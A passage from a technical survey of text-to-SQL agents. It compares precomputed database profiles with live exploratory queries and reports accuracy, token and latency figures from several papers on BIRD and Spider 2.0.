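| List the distinct values of "channel" | web, store, phone | Filter on "web", not "online" |
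| For each status, count the sales and the ratings | 1: 46,900 sales, 19,000 ratings; 0: 3,100 sales, no ratings | 0 probably means cancelled |
| Get the range and mean of "amount" | 199 to 489,900, mean 7,450 | Could be dollars or cents |
| Add up "amount" where status is 1 and channel is "web" | 27,376 sales, total 198,476,000 | A candidate answer |
| Repeat the count for every status and channel | The groups add up to 50,000 sales | The filters have not lost any rows |

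The agent has rebuilt the relevant parts of the profile in a few queries. Unlike the profile, the queries also show that no sale with status 0 has a rating, which makes sense if those sales never went through. But the table doesn't show the unit of "amount", so the answer is either $198 million or $1.98 million, and the final check passes with either figure.

Live queries can therefore replace the lines without an asterisk in the earlier summary. The added descriptions are harder to replace. An agent can sometimes infer what a code means from other columns, but it can't infer the unit of an amount that way.

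### What does live exploration add?

PV-SQL, a text-to-SQL system from Tian and Zhang, makes this kind of exploration a fixed stage. The model receives the question, the schema, any hints and the results of earlier probes. It either writes another small query, such as one that lists five distinct values of a column, or judges that it has enough information to stop. It also records its findings. It can run up to five probes per question and averages 2.65.

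An ablation with GPT-4o on BIRD's 1,534 development questions measured what the probes contribute:

| | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| Input tokens per question | 1,068 | 3,805 |
| Output tokens per question | 67 | 248 |
| Time per question | 1.0 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

Probing let the model answer about 46 more questions correctly but took more than three times the tokens and time. Most of the benefit came from the first few probes, with accuracy already at 64.9% under a limit of three. Very weak models may not benefit. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny open model, scored 11.1% with the full PV-SQL system and 13.1% with a simple prompt to reason step by step.

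The version without probing had the schema and BIRD's hints but no profile, so a good summary might have been enough for some of those 46 questions.

A probe that lists only five values can mislead just as a short preview can. Exploration also doesn't guarantee that the final query fits the question. In PV-SQL's worked example, the user asks about orders "shipped late in 2023". The final query selects orders *placed* in 2023, so it includes a December order that shipped late, in January 2024. PV-SQL's automatic check passes the query because the check only requires "2023" to appear somewhere in it.

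*APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument against prepared profiles. A profile is written before anyone asks a question, so it has to cover the whole database. Most of it is then irrelevant to any one question, and it may still lack a fact that the question needs. The APEX-SQL system instead writes a plan without looking at the schema, then runs queries to test the plan's assumptions against the data. It is guided by a set of rules about what to test. For example, if the plan involves ranking, the system checks the column for missing values.

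They tested eight models on 120 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, giving every model the correct tables and columns. One condition allowed exploration. Another did not, but the models could still correct a query after an error message. A third replaced exploration with notes that GPT-5 had drawn from the reference query, such as how to join the tables.

| Model | No exploration | Exploration | Notes from the reference query |
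|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 45.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 38.3% | 48.3% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.2% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.2% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.8% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.5% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Every model improved with exploration, by 6 to 22 questions. The notes resemble an ideal summary written for a single question, yet six of the eight models scored within four questions of their result with the notes when they explored instead (last column). A capable agent can apparently find most of what such a note would contain, once it has the right tables.

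Cao and colleagues say that stronger models gain more. This is only roughly true, since Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score without exploration but gained only half as much as GPT-4.1.

This exploration takes many queries. The four models for which the paper gives counts averaged between five and eleven exploratory queries per attempt. The system makes eight attempts per question and chooses the most common result, so one answer takes roughly 40 to 85 exploratory queries.

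Exploration was less successful at choosing columns. An initial filter cut the average database from 3,430 columns to 383 and kept every needed column for 97.5% of questions. Agents then inspected the data and cut the list to 57 columns, which included every needed column for only 77.5% of questions. Inspecting the data still helped, since the figure was 68.3% without it. But the 383 columns take up only about 7,000 tokens, so a strong model could probably have read them all.

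*ReFoRCE* (Deng, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) points out that sample rows often show too narrow a range of values and can lead a model to a wrong answer. Its system also explores the data before answering. The model chooses columns that might be useful and writes more than ten queries about them, from simple to complex, each returning at most 100 rows. The system scored 31.3% on Spider 2.0-Snow, compared with about 20% for an earlier agent, but it also used voting and repeated correction, so the difference isn't due to exploration alone.

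ReForce treats an empty result or a column of only zeros as a mistake and tries again. This would catch the query that filters on the word "completed", but it would also reject a correct zero, such as the number of phone sales that customers cancelled on a quiet day.

The same idea works for long text. In 2025, researchers at MIT introduced recursive language models, which keep the whole input outside the context window as a variable in a Python session. Along with the question, the model still gets a description of the input, though a very short one, such as its length. It writes code to search the text or split it up, and can send each piece to a separate model call. In a task like those in *Oolong*, the separate calls could sort the messages into categories while ordinary code counted them.

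### Why prepare anything in advance?

ProSPy takes the opposite approach and profiles each database once, because Yang and colleagues noticed that exploring agents keep repeating the same checks. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) also found repetition when GPT-4o-mini attempted each BIRD question 50 times. Often fewer than 10% to 20% of the component operations in the resulting queries were distinct. But these were repeated attempts at the same question, which should overlap more than queries for different questions.

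A second experiment in the same paper, more relevant to summaries, tested OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks that each combined two databases, with and without background hints from experts, such as which column held the relevant information. With hints, the average number of queries per attempt fell from 12.7 to 10.4. Queries that inspected particular columns fell by 28%, and partial attempts at the answer fell by 37%. The paper does not report whether the hints made the answers more accurate.

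A system can also store an agent's own exploration. Biswal, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSM*, have a model invent practice questions about each database. An agent explores the data to answer them, and the system files its steps under headings. When a real question arrives, the agent reads the notes from the most similar practice question. On 75 questions from Spider 2.0-Lite, the results were:

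| | Without stored notes | With stored notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17.3% | 52.0% |
| Average steps | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| Input tokens | 360,000 | 352,000 |
| Time | 349 seconds | 252 seconds |

The agent could explore the database in both versions. Part of the benefit may come from a step limit, since an agent that uses fewer steps exploring has more left for the answer.

However, the 35-point gain may overstate the benefit of the notes, because without them the system scored lower on this sample than an ordinary coding agent did on the full benchmark of 547 questions. On the full benchmark, AgentSM scored 44.8% and the ordinary agent 24.7%, both using Claude Sonnet 4, but that gap also includes the effect of new tools that combine common steps. AgentSM was also faster, but it used about 300,000 input tokens per question compared with the ordinary agent's 200,000, so the stored notes did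 not save tokens there.

The form of the notes seems to matter. In a small test with 20 questions, raw logs of past exploration led to five correct answers, the same as having no logs. Organizing the material under clear headings led to ten.

### Comparing the two with the same model

A direct test would take one agent and one set of questions and compare a prepared profile, live exploration, both and neither. None of these papers reports one. The closest comparison comes from separate papers that used GPT-4o on BIRD's development questions:

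| System | Source of information about the data | GPT-4o alone | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI-SQL | Metadata prepared once | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| PV-SQL | Probes for each question | 52.2% | 65.1% |
| APEX-SQL | Exploration for each question | – | 70.7% |

MCI-SQL has the highest score, but GPT-4o alone also scored 6.5 points higher in the MCI-SQL paper than in the PV-SQL paper, so the prompts or settings must have differed. Both systems scored about 13 points above GPT-4o alone in their own papers. Richer metadata added 2.8 points to MCI-SQL, and probing added a similar 3.0 points to PV-SQL. APEX-SQL had the advantage of making eight attempts and using a separate model to choose among them.

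Scores on Spider 2.0-Snow are even harder to compare. Cao and colleagues warn that the benchmark's scoring program became more lenient. One system, DSR-SQL, scored 35.3% under the old version and 52.8% under the new one. Reported results also use different models. ProSPy scored 60.5% with Claude Opus 4.5 but 40.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2, while APEX-SQL scored 53.0% with DeepSeek-R1. Changing the model moved ProSPy's score by about 20 points, more than the gap between either ProSPy score and APEX-SQL's.

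The only fair comparison of token use is Yang and colleagues' test of table selection, which ran each system on the same model. In that test, ProSPy used 29% fewer tokens than APEX-SQL and 6% fewer than ReForce, but it missed a needed table more often than either.

Preparing metadata in advance saves time overall only if people ask enough questions. MCI-SQL's metadata took about 3,700 seconds to build for one database, and PV-SQL's probes add about 2.4 seconds to each question, so building the metadata takes as long as probing for roughly 1,500 questions. But the metadata can be built overnight, while probes make users wait on every question. A simple profile without MCI-SQL's index and search for dependencies would also be much quicker to build.

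Live queries also reveal changes made since the profile was written, such as the new refund code, and values too rare to include in a short profile.

The two methods overlap in practice. When a query in APEX-SQL returns more than 30 rows, the system gives the model a small profile of the result: the first ten rows, the row count, data types, number of distinct values and share of missing values. ProSPy queries the data after reading a profile of it. A sensible system would put units and code meanings in the summary, since queries often cannot recover them, and let the agent look up details that matter to only one question.

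### How well do newer agents do?

The best recent agents make far fewer mistakes than the systems above. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a tool for querying databases and allowed it up to eight queries per question. The agent correctly answered 97.4% of 227 new questions about databases published after the model's training data ended. Language models did most of the checking of these questions, which were easier than BIRD's, on which the same agent scored 77.3%.

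This agent still had a summary of sorts. Its tool could print the schema with three sample rows per table, and for BIRD it added column descriptions. The experiment did not include a version without them.

Such an ablation is difficult on public benchmarks because models can answer from memory. Given only the question and the database name, Opus wrote queries that returned the reference result for 79% to 95% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and it often reproduced the reference query word for word. Tests of summaries on new models therefore need new or disguised data. When the team renamed every table and column in one set of databases and reworded the questions, the agent's accuracy on the questions sent to it stayed at about 72%, which suggests that it could also work without memorised queries.

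Memon and colleagues also tested whether every question needs an agent. Their small local model reads the schema, descriptions and sample values once. It then proposes up to 32 queries, runs them and picks the one that scores best. If its confidence is low, it passes the question to Opus.

On the new databases, the small model answered 45% of the questions itself and got 96.1% of those right. Together, the two models answered 94.3% of all questions correctly and cost 20% less than Opus alone, which answered 97.4% correctly. The seven-question difference was not statistically significant. For nearly half the questions, then, reading a good description once was usually enough.

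### What do database products show the model?

Companies usually connect agents to their databases through a fixed set of tools, and these tools determine what the model sees first. *Sophrosyne* (Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan, 2026) reviewed the tools of 12 database products and found two designs. Google Spanner and PlanetScale give the model the whole schema at once. The other ten, including Google BigQuery, Amazon Redshift, Azure SQL and MotherDuck, first list the table names and let the model open tables one at a time.

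Opening tables one at a time saves tokens, but the agent has to guess which ones matter. The team built a server that works this way and tested three models on 157 questions. The agents inspected up to 65% more tables than the reference queries used, and raising the reasoning effort made little difference. Some of the extra tables ended up in incorrect queries.

A small addition to the first reply helped. Along with the table names, the server listed the tables that a search had judged irrelevant to the question:

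| Model | Table names only | With a list of irrelevant tables | With a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.6% | 39.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.4% | 42.7% | 45.9% |

The realistic list raised the number of correct answers by at most six, which is statistically significant only if no question changed from right to wrong. The search behind this list found only 82.5% of the needed tables and so labelled the rest irrelevant. The perfect list came from the reference queries, so it revealed part of the answer. Running all 157 questions with GPT-5.4 cost $21.79 before the addition and $21.51 after it.

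Jivrajani and colleagues did not run the whole-schema design or measure its accuracy. They calculated that it would use up to 5.7 times as many schema tokens as necessary, compared with up to twice as many for opening tables one at a time. They tested their own server, so the results do not include error rates for BigQuery or the other commercial products.
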